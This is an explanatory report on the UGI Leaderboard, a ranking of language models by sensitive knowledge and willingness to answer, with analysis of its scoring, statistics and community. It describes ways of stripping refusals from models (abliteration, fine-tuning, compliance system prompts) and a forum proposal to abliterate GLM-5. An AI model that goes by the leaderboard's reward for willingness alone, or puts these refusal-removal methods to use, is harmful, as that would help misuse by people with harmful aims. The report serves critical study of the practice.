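# The UGI Leaderboard: how it ranks language models by willingness to answer sensitive questions

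## What the leaderboard is and who uses it

The Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) Leaderboard is a public ranking of language models on Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists publish AI models for others to download. It tests how much sensitive or controversial information a model has learned and will provide. Most language model rankings reward right answers in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, but on this one a model loses points for declining to answer a question it could answer correctly.

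A volunteer who uses the name DontPlanToEnd has run the *UGI Leaderboard* since early 2024. It is a long table that visitors can sort, filter and search, with one model in each row. The two most important columns are the UGI score and the W/10 score. The UGI score, out of 100, measures how much sensitive information a model both knows and will give. The W/10 score rates willingness from 0 to 10, and a higher score means the model refuses less often and follows the user's instructions more closely. Other columns cover general knowledge, writing and political leaning.

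### The models in the table

Some models on the leaderboard are closed, which means people can use them only through the developer's own service. The rest are open-weight, which means a developer such as Meta has published the model's parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and alter it. Parameters are the numbers set during training. A language model usually has billions of them, and "70B" in a model's name means 70 billion.

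Before releasing a model, most developers give it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. A reply that declines the user's request is called a refusal. Safety training changes the model's parameters, so anyone who has the parameters can change them again. If the resulting model refuses less than the original, this report calls it a modified model. The people who make these models call them "uncensored", which implies that refusals are a form of censorship.

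The terms for common ways of modifying a model appear throughout the leaderboard. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples. A merge combines the parameters of several models into a new one. Abliteration alters the parameters directly, without retraining, to suppress refusals. Few home computers can hold a large model at full precision, so volunteers also make quantized copies, which are compressed versions with less precise parameters that run on ordinary hardware. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It doesn't change the parameters, but it can change how often the model refuses.

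One model can go through several of these steps, with many people modifying it. In January 2025, a prolific builder who goes by SicariusSicariiStuff released a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model called Negative_LLAMA_70B. Other people then used it in more than 400 merges, according to the page for a later model, *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (SicariusSicariiStuff, 2026). About 300 of them were still online in 2026, after Hugging Face had begun to limit storage. Any of those merges could in principle get its own row on the leaderboard.

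### One volunteer and a queue of requests

The first files in DontPlanToEnd's *UGI-Leaderboard* date from around March 2024. In June of that year, its file history showed 118 recorded changes and one contributor. A copy from around mid-2025 showed 675 changes and still only one contributor. Nobody has attached a real name or an institution to the project. Its publicly visible funding comes from donations through a button on the page.

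The leaderboard has gained likes on Hugging Face at a fairly steady rate. It had 138 in June 2024, 746 in April 2025, about 1,210 by November 2025, roughly 1,850 in June 2026 and about 2,200 by 12 November 2026. That works out at roughly 60 to 90 new likes a month throughout. Likes are a weak measure of use, though, because liking a page takes one click, and the counts don't show how many visitors go on to download a model or what they do with it.

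The leaderboard's forum is better evidence that people use it. The forum grew from 8 threads in June 2024 to 699 in November 2026, and many of the posts are requests to test a particular model. Builders can also send requests by email. In one thread, *Eval request*, zelk12 posted only a model's name in February 2025, and the maintainer, DontPlanToEnd, closed the thread the same day. In June 2026, DontPlanToEnd's recent activity still mostly concerned such requests.

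Which models get listed therefore depends partly on who asks. When the leaderboard went quiet for a while in 2024, BigHuggyD raised the possibility in *Is it just me* that it had ended. The maintainer, DontPlanToEnd, replied that the project was not over and that, although there was no time to test hundreds of models, they would gladly test individual ones people recommended. Until the end of that year, testing meant typing prompts to each model by hand. A model with an active builder or an enthusiastic fan had a better chance of an early test than an equally good one that nobody mentioned. The fan didn't need to know the builder. In 2024, async0x42 got someone else's model tested and, in *Added to the UGI leaderboard*, shared the scores with its maker, who had never looked at the benchmark before.

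DontPlanToEnd, who maintains the leaderboard, has said that they do not expect most models to be fully "uncensored" by default, and that they set out to test whether models can be when a user wants them to be. Late in 2024, in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the maintainer asked users how the next edition should treat system prompts. Testing every question both with and without special instructions would have halved the number of questions. The maintainer leaned towards basing the main score on answers given without special instructions, because people would rather "search for a model that is willing to do what they want" however they use it. The leaderboard began as a guide for people choosing a model and remains one, so reading it as a safety audit departs from its original purpose.

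### Competing for first place

People who make modified models use high rankings as publicity. SicariusSicariiStuff updated the page for *Negative LLAMA 70B* (2025) to record a UGI score of 51.5, the highest of any 70-billion-parameter model as of 13 January 2025. Fifteen months later, the same builder's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* came first in that size class, and the builder announced it under the heading "The most powerful 70B model in the world". The heading overstates the result, because the leaderboard tests sensitive knowledge and willingness to answer, not coding or mathematics. The builder concedes on the same page that other versions of the model were better at coding.

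Builders can also claim first place within a size class. A page that Ellee3 (2025) edited claims first place in July 2025, on both UGI and W/10, among models under 70 billion parameters. Several builders can claim first place at once by defining size classes differently, and their claims may all be true. To interpret "number one on UGI" on a model's page, a reader needs to know which column, size class and month it refers to.

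In a 2026 thread on the leaderboard's forum, *Someone should Heretic/Abliterate zai-org/GLM-5*, a user proposed a way to take first place. (Heretic is a tool for removing safety training.) GLM-5, an open-weight model, had a UGI score of 54.56 even though its W/10 score was only 0.8, close to the bottom of the scale. The user reasoned that a version with its refusals suppressed might score near 80 and top the leaderboard, and urged anyone with spare computing power to try. The figure of 80 was a guess based on a correlation of 0.6 between the two columns, and the user admitted that things are not always so linear. Someone else replied that several such versions already existed and that the forum was the wrong place to request one.

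In the same exchange, the user said that many people want the top spot because the test is private and has a decent reputation. DontPlanToEnd keeps the questions secret so that builders cannot train their models on the answers. This makes a high rank harder to fake and therefore more useful in advertising. This is one user's account of other people's motives, but the model pages support it.

Model builders also use the leaderboard to choose models to merge. In 2024 an experimental merge combined some of the best 8-billion-parameter models in each of the leaderboard's categories to try to combine their strengths. A user called v000000 published it with the name of the leaderboard's maintainer, DontPlanToEnd, in its title. DontPlanToEnd also asked mradermacher, who makes quantized copies of other people's models, to produce smaller versions. Despite this involvement, DontPlanToEnd's profile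 listed no public models or datasets in June 2026, so the maintainer does not seem to enter models regularly. Another builder has combined several of the leaderboard's columns into a composite score, the *UGI Index*, for choosing a model that fits a given computer.

The maintainer and the builders are on good terms. When a rebuilt edition came out in January 2025, SicariusSicariiStuff called it "absolutely fantastic" in *The new leader is fantastic!* and singled out the new test of political leaning for praise. A second user was pleased that the models they most enjoyed ranked very high. Both remarks are no doubt sincere, but neither is much evidence that the test is accurate. SicariusSicariiStuff had a model at the top of its size class that month, and people tend to think a ranking is right when their favourite models do well in it.

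### The case for such a ranking, and the case against

People who want fewer refusals often cite fiction as a reason. *Negative LLAMA 70B*'s builder, for example, wanted characters to behave like people in a story, so that they tire on a long journey and may hit back unprompted if the player seriously angers them. The builder also promised that the model would analyse the works of the Marquis de Sade in graphic detail without refusing. A novelist or literature student could have ordinary reasons to want either, and a model that treats every dark theme as a harmful request is a poor tool for them.

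Others are tired of refusals they find pointless. In a 2026 forum thread, *Top 5 models i can run with my hardware*, a user asked for a model to help "reason about complex topics" and complained that ChatGPT had gotten worse since GPT-4. A commenter recommended using the UGI Leaderboard to screen models for refusals, but not to rank their intelligence, because a model that answers more directly may feel smarter but can still be wrong. The commenter suggested making a shortlist from the table and then testing those models on the user's own questions.

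Another argument is about control, and people tend to make it more heatedly. Someone opened a thread under one "uncensored" model titled *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL* and threatened to call the "internet police" about "thought crimes". The post reads like a joke, and most people who replied treated it as one, but a few answered seriously. One wrote that people should be free to choose their own values, and that neutrality in AI models deserves the same defence as neutrality on the internet. This argument rests on a view about ownership. If a model runs on my computer, its developer has no more right to decide what it will discuss than the maker of a word processor has to decide what I type.

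The remaining reason is research. The builder of *RICO GGUF* says the purpose is to study how far advanced AI could help real criminals, and that the models are not for unrestricted public use. Downloaders must certify that they belong to an eligible group, such as lawyers. People who study misuse do need models that do not refuse, but anyone prepared to lie can easily make this declaration, and the builder concedes in the warning that the model could do harm once downloaded.

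One objection to the leaderboard is that ranking models by willingness also advertises models without safeguards. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) reports broader complaints about such models in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that frontier capability is now "available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the supply of such models on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward grants that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but argues that this is different from handing the finished product to everybody.

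Kurtz and Woodward were discussing the hosting of modified models, but Woodward's point also applies to ranking them. Hugging Face offers thousands of modified models, many of them poor. The leaderboard helps users find the ones that refuse little and still know a lot, and the chance to rank first gives builders a reason to make more of them. Some builders openly advertise their models for disreputable uses. For example, the page with the July 2025 claim promises help with "anything and everything you probably shouldn't be doing".

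Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, defended removing refusals to Stokel-Walker. He said it "turns a model into an answering machine" and does not decide what anyone will ask it. Hugging Face's content policy makes a similar distinction. It forbids models *designed* to break into systems or write malicious code, and a model can lack safeguards without having been designed for either. Enforcement has been inconsistent. In early October 2026 the company took down a model whose maker had marketed it for offensive hacking, while others with similar labels stayed up, and it did not tell Stokel-Walker why. Even Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish the scientific basis for abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn".

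Weidmann's defence works better for a tool or a single model than for a ranking. A tool or model works the same way for every user, but the leaderboard rewards willingness alone, and the people who compete on it make their models more willing in response. It is harder to say how much harm this adds. The models would exist without the leaderboard, their makers label them openly, and a patient user could find a good one through forums. The extra help probably matters most to people with little skill or patience, including most of the novelists and some of the would-be criminals.

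Users themselves also face a risk. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025), which includes the UGI Leaderboard in its references, treats rankings as a way for an attacker to spread a harmful model widely. A high rank attracts downloads from strangers, but the leaderboard's scores measure what a model knows and whether it will answer, so they don't show whether someone has hidden something harmful in it.

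## How a model is scored

DontPlanToEnd ran one edition of the leaderboard's test through 2024 and replaced it in January 2025 with a rebuilt edition that has new questions. Scores from the two editions are therefore not comparable, even though UGI and W/10 kept their names.

### The 2024 edition

For the first edition, DontPlanToEnd wrote about 65 private questions and tasks, which covered five subjects:

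- *Unruly*: knowledge of activities that people generally frown on.
- *Internet*: knowledge of all sorts of internet information, from professional to deviant.
- *Stats*: statistics on uncomfortable topics.
- *Writing*: the ability to write and understand offensive stories and jokes.
- *PolContro*: knowledge of politically or socially controversial information.

The UGI score was the average of a model's scores in the five subjects. If the subjects were about the same size, each had about 13 questions, so one more correct answer added roughly 1.5 points to a UGI score out of 100.

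Some questions were multiple choice, and others required the model to fill in a blank or write a short answer. DontPlanToEnd typed them all in by hand because, as they told razvanab in *Last Update*, they had "never gotten around to programming an automated system". A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently each time. DontPlanToEnd turned off most of this randomness, so a model usually gave the same answer again.

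W/10 came from a small subset of the UGI questions. One forum user worked out from the gaps between scores that the subset had only 11 questions. They tested how far a user could push a model before it departed from its instructions, refused, or added an ethical disclaimer. A model could therefore have a high UGI score and a low W/10 if it gave accurate sensitive facts but refused to turn them into something it treated as dangerous, or if it answered correctly and then added a paragraph on why the question was immoral.

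A third score, I/10, was meant to show intelligence. DontPlanToEnd calculated it by averaging a model's results on the UGI questions that correlated best with parameter count. Larger models tend to know more, so a question they get right more often probably tests knowledge. But DontPlanToEnd added the score after testing many models, and nearly all the available questions were designed to provoke refusals, so an intelligent model that refused often still got a low I/10.

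In *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, Hampetiudo proposed averaging the three scores to find good models. DontPlanToEnd pointed out that W/10 and I/10 were already subsets of UGI, so the average would have counted some questions more than once.

### Compressed copies and the compliance prompt

DontPlanToEnd tested every open-weight model as a quantized copy in the Q4_K_M format, which stores most parameters in about four bits each instead of the usual sixteen. Most people who run models at home use compressed copies, so testing these copies came closer to what they would experience. Using them also made testing affordable, especially for models with 405 billion parameters.

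In *Love the UGI Leaderboard. We should add a quantized category*, Joseph717171 worried that compression would affect the results, but was satisfied after learning that every model was compressed to the same level. The maintainer had kept links to many, but not all, of the copies they used, so an outsider could not always find the exact file used for a score.

The compression probably had little effect on the models' performance. A commenter on *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions* posted results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The model scored 64.64 in the Q4_K_M format and 65.23 in Q8_0, which takes up over 70% more space. MMLU does not test refusals, but DontPlanToEnd's impression was that compression hardly changed those either. Still, it put open-weight models at a slight disadvantage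 against closed ones, which ran on their developers' own services. The maintainer later gave this as a reason to use larger copies.

The system prompt probably mattered more. For most of the test, DontPlanToEnd used a short one that asked the model to comply fully, whatever its moral or legal objections. They did not want to penalize a model for not doing something it hadn't been asked to do. They knew of stronger prompts but chose one that anybody could have written. It usually reduced refusals, but a few models refused more, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which did so because it objected to the prompt itself. The 2024 scores therefore measure how models behaved when explicitly asked to comply.

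### A short story and a list of anime ratings

Two of the tasks had their own tabs on the leaderboard. Neither used the compliance prompt or involved sensitive information, but both counted towards UGI.

In one of them, the model wrote a short story on a set topic. DontPlanToEnd, the leaderboard's maintainer, rated each story from 0 to 1 for writing quality and how well it followed the prompt. They also calculated 13 statistics about each story's words and sentences and used them to train a regression. The regression finds the weights that best turn the statistics into the maintainer's ratings, so it can predict a rating for a new story from its statistics alone.

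The tab showed three of the statistics. The first measured how similar the story's sentences were to each other, and lower was better. The second, the SMOG index, estimates how many years of education a reader needs, and higher was better. The third, Yule's K, rises when a writer repeats words, so lower was better.

Only the regression's prediction counted towards UGI, not the maintainer's own rating. This made the scoring more consistent, but it still reflected DontPlanToEnd's taste, because the regression was trained only on their ratings. And because the prediction was based on statistics about words, a story with a rich vocabulary and varied sentences could score well even if its events made no sense. The maintainer acknowledged that a ranking based on one short story per model would not be perfect.

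The other task was to predict one person's taste in anime. The model received about 300 of the person's ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, and had to guess the person's ratings for a shorter list of other titles. The score combined the average gap between the guesses and the real ratings, the correlation between them, and the spread of the guesses.

The average gap would have been misleading by itself. If the person gave most titles a 7, a model that guessed 7 every time would have a small average gap without having learned anything about the person's taste. The spread of its guesses would show this. According to the maintainer, a standard deviation below 0.5 meant that a model had mostly repeated one number, and 1.7 to 2.3 was a good range. Models that gave every title the same rating, skipped titles or went outside the scale got no score and appeared in a separate list.

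DontPlanToEnd thought the task should have used several people's ratings, which would have produced fewer freak results. But any change to the questions meant retesting every model by hand, so they left this change for the next edition.

### What the maintainer planned for 2025, and what came out

Late in 2024, in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the maintainer listed the changes they hoped to make:

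- an automated system for testing models;
- no more multiple-choice questions, so that models could not get lucky;
- more questions unrelated to censorship, to make the intelligence score more accurate;
- willingness scores both with and without a system prompt asking for compliance;
- larger copies of open-weight models, in the Q8_0 format;
- many more rating predictions, and a better writing test that did not depend on the maintainer's own ratings;
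- a political test that would not count towards UGI;
- a filter to separate original models from fine-tuned models and merges.

Some of these plans changed during the discussion. DontPlanToEnd came to prefer Q6_K, a format between Q4_K_M and Q8_0, because a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 333 GB in Q6_K and 432 GB in Q8_0. They also planned a main UGI score without the compliance prompt and a second willingness score to show the prompt's effect.

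The political test changed too. The maintainer first considered the Political Compass, a well-known quiz with one economic and one social axis. Users objected that two axes were too few, and DontPlanToEnd began to favour a quiz with twelve and also wanted to remove the "neutral" option, which a model could use to avoid taking the test. One user suggested making models answer in character to see whether their usual opinions would change, but the maintainer wanted to measure the opinions each model tends to express by default.

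DontPlanToEnd then announced in *Model Testing Paused During Update Transition* that they would add no more models until they had written enough questions to double or triple the test, to roughly 130 to 195 questions. They set that target before writing the questions, and outsiders cannot count them because the test is private.

The new edition was online by mid-January 2025. On January 13, the maintainer closed BigHuggyD's December test request, and SicariusSicariiStuff claimed first place among 70-billion-parameter models. Around that time, DontPlanToEnd also uploaded new program files and moved the old results into a separate file.

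Several of the planned changes clearly took effect. The new files included a list of political ideologies, and SicariusSicariiStuff praised the political test within weeks. A general knowledge score called NatInt replaced I/10. It seems the filter for original, fine-tuned and merged models was added too, because by December 2025 a third-party site that re-ranks DontPlanToEnd's data could sort models by these types.

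There is less evidence about automated testing. BigHuggyD's request stayed open for a month during the changeover, while the maintainer closed zelk12's in February 2025 on the day it was submitted. That fits a faster system, but it doesn't prove how the test was run. The change to W/10 does not match the original plan, because its two parts in the present edition separate two kinds of unwilling behaviour rather than answers with and without a compliance prompt.

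### The present edition

UGI now has three categories in place of the five subjects: hazardous topics, adult or controversial entertainment, and sensitive social and political topics. Each has a score out of 10. Two models with the same UGI score can be good at very different things, so a novelist might care most about the entertainment score, and someone worried about misuse would look first at the score for hazardous topics.

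W/10 combines measures of direct refusal and adherence to instructions. The adherence measure covers models that appear to cooperate but do something other than what the user asked. For example, a model asked to write a cruel speech for a villain might have the villain apologize instead. A test that only checked for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss this.

NatInt is short for "natural intelligence" and covers general knowledge and reasoning. While planning it, DontPlanToEnd promised a separate set of questions containing nothing that could make a model refuse. If they kept to that, a cautious model can now get full credit for its knowledge, which I/10 did not allow. The third-party site lists separate ratings for textbook knowledge, pop culture and "world model" (a model's grasp of how the world works). It also rates writing on style, originality, repetition and the balance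 of dialogue, so a writing score no longer seems to depend on one story.

The political columns are useful for comparing models' leanings, but they do not affect the UGI score. They come from a quiz, and a model's answers may not predict what it writes when a user asks about a real election or law.

Other people's formulas sometimes circulate along with the leaderboard's scores. The *UGI Index*, for example, multiplies UGI by three and NatInt by two, adds both to the writing score, and multiplies the total by W/10. Its creator calls it a personal rule of thumb, and DontPlanToEnd does not use it to calculate UGI.

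### Working out one model's UGI score

The three category scores do not fully explain the UGI score. In a January 2026 example, Grok-4-0709, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 6.5, 7.5 and 7.3 in the categories. These average 7.1, or 71 out of 100, but the model's UGI score was 68.75.

The most likely explanation is that W/10 counts as a fourth part. Grok's W/10 was about 6, and the average of 6.5, 7.5, 7.3 and 6 is 6.83, or about 68 out of 100. A W/10 of 6.2 would give exactly 68.75. This would also fit the 2024 edition, which included the willingness questions in UGI.

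This formula is an inference from one model's scores, and other formulas could fit them too. The categories might have unequal weights, for instance because UGI averages all the questions together and some categories have more of them. If the other two categories counted equally, the hazardous category would need about 58% of the total weight to produce Grok's score. That is possible, but a simple average of four parts requires fewer assumptions.

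If the inference is right, a quarter of the UGI score measures willingness alone, and each extra point of W/10 adds 2.5 points to UGI even if the model gives no more correct answers in the three categories. Refusals in those categories also lower the score.

The formula also helps to explain the forum user's prediction about GLM-5, which had a UGI score of 54.56 and a W/10 of 0.8. Given those two figures, its three category scores would have to average about 7.0, nearly the same as Grok's. Raising its W/10 alone to 10 would bring its UGI score to about 77.6, close to the user's guess of 80. In practice, suppressing refusals could also change the category scores, either by making the model answer more questions or by damaging its knowledge.

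### Comparing scores from different editions

| Score | 2024 edition | Present edition |
|---|---|---|
| UGI | Average of five subjects | Three categories, probably averaged with W/10 |
| W/10 | Subset of the UGI questions, with a compliance prompt | Direct refusal and adherence to instructions |
| Intelligence | I/10, from UGI questions that tracked model size | NatInt, a test of general knowledge and reasoning |
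| Writing | Offensive stories and jokes, plus a style score for one story | Separate writing score |
| Politics | Knowledge of controversial topics, within UGI | Also a measure of political leaning, outside UGI |

The scores in the middle column cannot be compared with those in the right column. A model whose UGI score rose from 40 in 2024 to 50 in 2025 did not necessarily improve, because the questions changed. W/10 scores are not comparable either, even though both editions use a scale from 0 to 10. I/10 and NatInt also measure different things, since a refusal could lower a model's I/10 score without indicating a lack of intelligence.

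Scores from the 2024 edition can still be useful for comparing models within that edition. But model pages often stay online for years, and builders may never update the scores on them. If a page gives a UGI score from 2024, the reader needs to find that model's score in the current table before comparing it with a newer model. If DontPlanToEnd never retested the older model, the two can't be compared directly on the leaderboard.

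## How far a score can be trusted

Even within one edition, a reader can misjudge models by looking at a single column or treating a small gap between two models as a real difference.

### Reading UGI and W/10 together

A model with high UGI and W/10 scores rarely refuses sensitive questions and answers many of them correctly. A model with a high W/10 but a low UGI will attempt almost any question but get many wrong. This may be the worst combination for someone who wants facts, because a confident wrong answer is harder to notice than a refusal.

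GLM-5 has the opposite profile. *Someone should Heretic/Abliterate zai-org/GLM-5* quotes scores of 54.56 for UGI and 0.8 for W/10, which suggest that the model knows a great deal but often refuses to answer.

When a model's UGI and W/10 scores are both low, the reader can't tell whether it doesn't know the answers or won't give them, since it gets no credit for an answer it withholds. If its NatInt score is high, the model may know more than it says, although good general knowledge doesn't guarantee knowledge of sensitive topics.

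W/10 also seems to make up about a quarter of UGI, so the two columns would correlate to some extent even if willingness had no effect on the rest of the test. The correlation of 0.6 behind the forum prediction about GLM-5 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### How many questions lie behind a gap

In late 2024, in the thread *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the user AphidHf noticed that W/10 scores were all rounded multiples of 10/11 and inferred that they rested on 11 questions. If AphidHf was right, the four highest possible scores were 10, 9.1, 8.2 and 7.3, each one question apart. But another user in the thread mentioned a W/10 of 8.5, which no whole number of passes out of 11 can produce. That user may have misremembered, or some answers may have earned partial credit. DontPlanToEnd did not dispute the count and agreed that more questions would help.

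AphidHf asked for error ranges and recommended the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a sample. It treats the 11 questions as a random sample of all the similar questions someone could have asked, and estimates what share of that larger pool the model would pass. If a model passes a proportion p of n questions, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

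For 11 questions, this gives:

| Questions passed | W/10 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 11 | 10 | 74% to 100% |
| 10 of 11 | 9.1 | 62% to 98% |
| 9 of 11 | 8.2 | 52% to 95% |
| 8 of 11 | 7.3 | 43% to 90% |

A model with a perfect W/10 might therefore comply with only three quarters of such requests. The more familiar textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives absurd intervals here, with no width for 11 of 11 and an upper limit of 108% for 10 of 11. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using that theorem for language model tests, which rarely have enough independent samples for it. They found other frequentist methods and Bayesian intervals much more reliable.

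AphidHf concluded that scores of 10, 9.1 and 8.2 were indistinguishable, but that a model with 7.3 was worse than one with 10 at 95% confidence. The second claim is too strong. Suppose two equally willing models make 11 attempts each and fail three in total. The probability that a given one of them has all three failures, and so scores 7.3 against the other's 10, is (11 × 10 × 9) / (22 × 21 × 20), or 0.107. Even this one-sided probability is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

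DontPlanToEnd did not see what the error range would measure, because they were not collecting random samples, their nearly deterministic settings usually reproduced the same answers, and every model faced the same questions. The last two reasons address the worries that repeating the test would give very different results and that some models got easier questions.

Using the same questions also allows a paired comparison, which looks only at the questions where two models differ. The gap between 7.3 and 10 is still not significant at the 0.05 level. The models differ on three questions, and if each difference were equally likely to favour either model, the probability that all three would favour the higher scorer is 0.125. A model with a perfect 10 would have to beat the other on five questions, giving the other a score of 5.5, to bring that probability below 0.05.

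The reply doesn't address whether 11 different questions would have put the models in the same order. AphidHf imagined DontPlanToEnd writing a second test with new questions on the same topics, and asked how likely a model that scored 9.1 on the first would be to score 10 on the second. Using deterministic settings doesn't resolve this, and it can also hide borderline behaviour. A model may comply with a request every time in the test but only 55% of the time on a user's computer under ordinary settings.

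AphidHf suggested asking each question eight times with some randomness. This would reveal borderline cases, but eight answers to one question are less informative than answers to eight different questions. Another suggestion was to arrange the questions from mild to extreme, adding milder ones if the strictest model refused them all and harsher ones if the most permissive model refused none. Questions that every model passes, or that every model fails, do not distinguish between models.

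UGI is steadier than W/10 because it uses more questions. The 2024 edition had about 65, so a score of 50 has a Wilson interval of roughly 38 to 62 if we treat each question as pass or fail. If the present edition reached its target of 130 to 195 questions, the margin is about 7 to 8.5 points either way. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a model is better.

The 2025 edition probably reduced the problem without solving it. Doubling or tripling the number of questions narrows an error range by roughly 30% to 40%. GLM-5's W/10 of 0.8 is not a multiple of 10/11, so the score no longer seems to be a simple count out of 11. But DontPlanToEnd did not list error ranges among the changes, and users still quote UGI scores to two decimal places. Even with the 400 questions AphidHf proposed, a model in the middle of the scale would have a margin of error of about half a point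 on W/10.

### The best of many attempts

AphidHf also wrote that a model with an 80% chance of passing each question was "pretty likely" to pass all 11 by luck. The probability is 0.8^11, or about 0.086, so a single model is unlikely to do it. But builders often release many variants of the same model. If the results of 20 variants are independent, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (1 − 0.086)^20, or about 0.83.

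Twenty is a realistic number of variants. Abliterlitics, a project that compares modified models, collected 23 variants of one Google model and noted that there might be more. It is less realistic to assume that the variants are independent. In the GLM-5 thread, one user complained that most of the modified versions someone had listed were copies of the first. Exact copies should get nearly the same score under DontPlanToEnd's settings, so 20 of them have little more chance of a lucky result than one. Variants with a common parent are also likely to pass and fail many of the same questions, which would bring the probability below 0.83.

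*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents a similar selection effect on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

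LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' error ranges overlapped, so the difference between their scores was noise. That is correct, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained from the noise. The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains by testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and give two figures, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. LMArena objects that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this gain to disappear as new votes arrive.

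The UGI Leaderboard receives no new votes, and its questions stay the same between editions, so a lucky score can last until DontPlanToEnd replaces the questions. A builder gains little by submitting the same model twice, and needs variants that behave differently to get another chance at a lucky score. Even if every variant's score is public, luck still affects which variants people notice, because visitors who sort the table see the luckiest ones first.

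Choosing models to merge by their scores can cause the same problem. One example is the 2024 merge of category leaders, of which DontPlanToEnd requested compressed copies. Each category had only about 13 questions, so some of those leaders were probably lucky as well as good, and the luck would not carry over to new questions.

One remedy is to retest the top models on new data. If a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel before release, LMArena plans to label the model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. DontPlanToEnd could similarly reserve some questions for retesting models near the top.

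### What secret questions protect, and what they hide

If builders could train on the answers, they would distort the ranking far more than luck does. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, Arena-Hard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 items and does not represent the live Arena. But the UGI test is also a fixed set, so LMArena's objection strengthens the case for keeping its questions private.

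Keeping the questions private does not prevent every way of tuning a model to the test. A builder can submit a version, look at its category scores and adjust the next version. Developers of closed models also receive the questions when DontPlanToEnd tests those models through the developers' services, although most of these developers have little reason to want a high UGI score.

Because the test is private, outsiders can't check whether a question is ambiguous, whether the expected answer is right or whether the topics are balanced. This matters especially for politically controversial facts, where people may disagree about the correct answer. AphidHf also questioned the deterministic settings, because testers normally use them so that others can repeat a test, and nobody else can repeat this one.

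*Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a comparison of modified versions of another Google model, tested each model on 400 prompts from a published collection. A 90% compliance rate on 400 prompts has a Wilson interval of about 87% to 93%. Because the prompts are public, anyone can repeat the test, but builders can also train on them. Good results on both public and private tests are therefore more convincing than good results on only one kind. DontPlanToEnd could make the private test easier to check by publishing questions from a retired edition.

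### The circular intelligence score

AphidHf also objected to I/10, the 2024 intelligence score. DontPlanToEnd had picked its questions by their correlation with parameter count, so larger models were bound to score well. AphidHf called this "circular analysis" and argued that the score measured size rather than intelligence, citing Grok and Falcon as large models that were "relatively dumb". Chance makes the problem worse, because a few of the roughly 65 candidate questions could correlate with model size by coincidence and be selected for the score anyway.

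DontPlanToEnd admitted that they "didn't have much to work with". Nobody can use I/10 as evidence that larger models are more intelligent. It is also a poor way to find an unusually capable small model, which many people with home computers want.

AphidHf proposed calculating intelligence only from the questions a model had answered, but also saw the danger. If ChatGPT refused 62 of 65 questions and got the other three right, it would score 100%. The Wilson interval for three correct answers out of three is 44% to 100%. The separate questions planned for NatInt are a better solution.

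W/10 had a milder form of the same problem. DontPlanToEnd, the maintainer, told Hampetiudo that its questions were the ones "best at ranking willingness". If DontPlanToEnd chose them after seeing the results, they suited the models already in the table and may have worked less well on later ones.

### When a user's experience contradicts the rank

In the planning thread, one user reported that Tiger Gemma v2 had a W/10 of only 8.5 although it seemed "uncensored" in their own tests, while UnslopNemo v2 had a 10 but refused more. DontPlanToEnd found the discrepancy hard to diagnose and suggested that the small number of questions, the system prompt, the prompt template and the model settings might all contribute.

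The user and the leaderboard could both be right. A gap of 1.5 points amounts to less than two questions out of 11, and the user may have asked about different topics. The compliance prompt could also have affected the two models differently. The user's tests were informal, so they don't prove the ranking was wrong.

A prompt template is the formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A good model can perform badly with the wrong template. On another leaderboard, a builder complained in *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation* that a model's scores had dropped when the organizers retested it with its template. That leaderboard kept only the latest result, whether or not the test had used the template.

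Compression is probably a smaller concern at the level DontPlanToEnd used in 2024. A commenter in the planning thread cited a comparison based on about 3,600 human votes. Preferences differed by only 3% between full-precision models and copies compressed to about four bits per parameter. People began to notice a difference at around three bits, and the difference was larger for smaller models. A heavily compressed copy may therefore not match the model's listed score.

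These problems support the forum advice to use the leaderboard only as a filter for refusals. The commenter in *Top 5 models i can run with my hardware* recommended then comparing three to five candidates on five to ten of the user's own prompts, with the same compression, template and settings. The commenter advised including one prompt with an answer the user can check, and repeating another to see whether the model is consistent. The commenter also suggested comparing a modified model with its original, since most of the modified model's general ability comes from the original. Ten prompts are no better statistically than 11 questions, but they test the model on what the user wants to do.

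### Multiplying the scores together

An index that combines several scores can still be unreliable if its formula gives a noisy score too much influence. The *UGI Index* multiplies the weighted sum of the other three scores by W/10. In the 2024 edition, one question could raise W/10 from 9.1 to 10, which would increase the index by about a tenth even if the other scores stayed the same.

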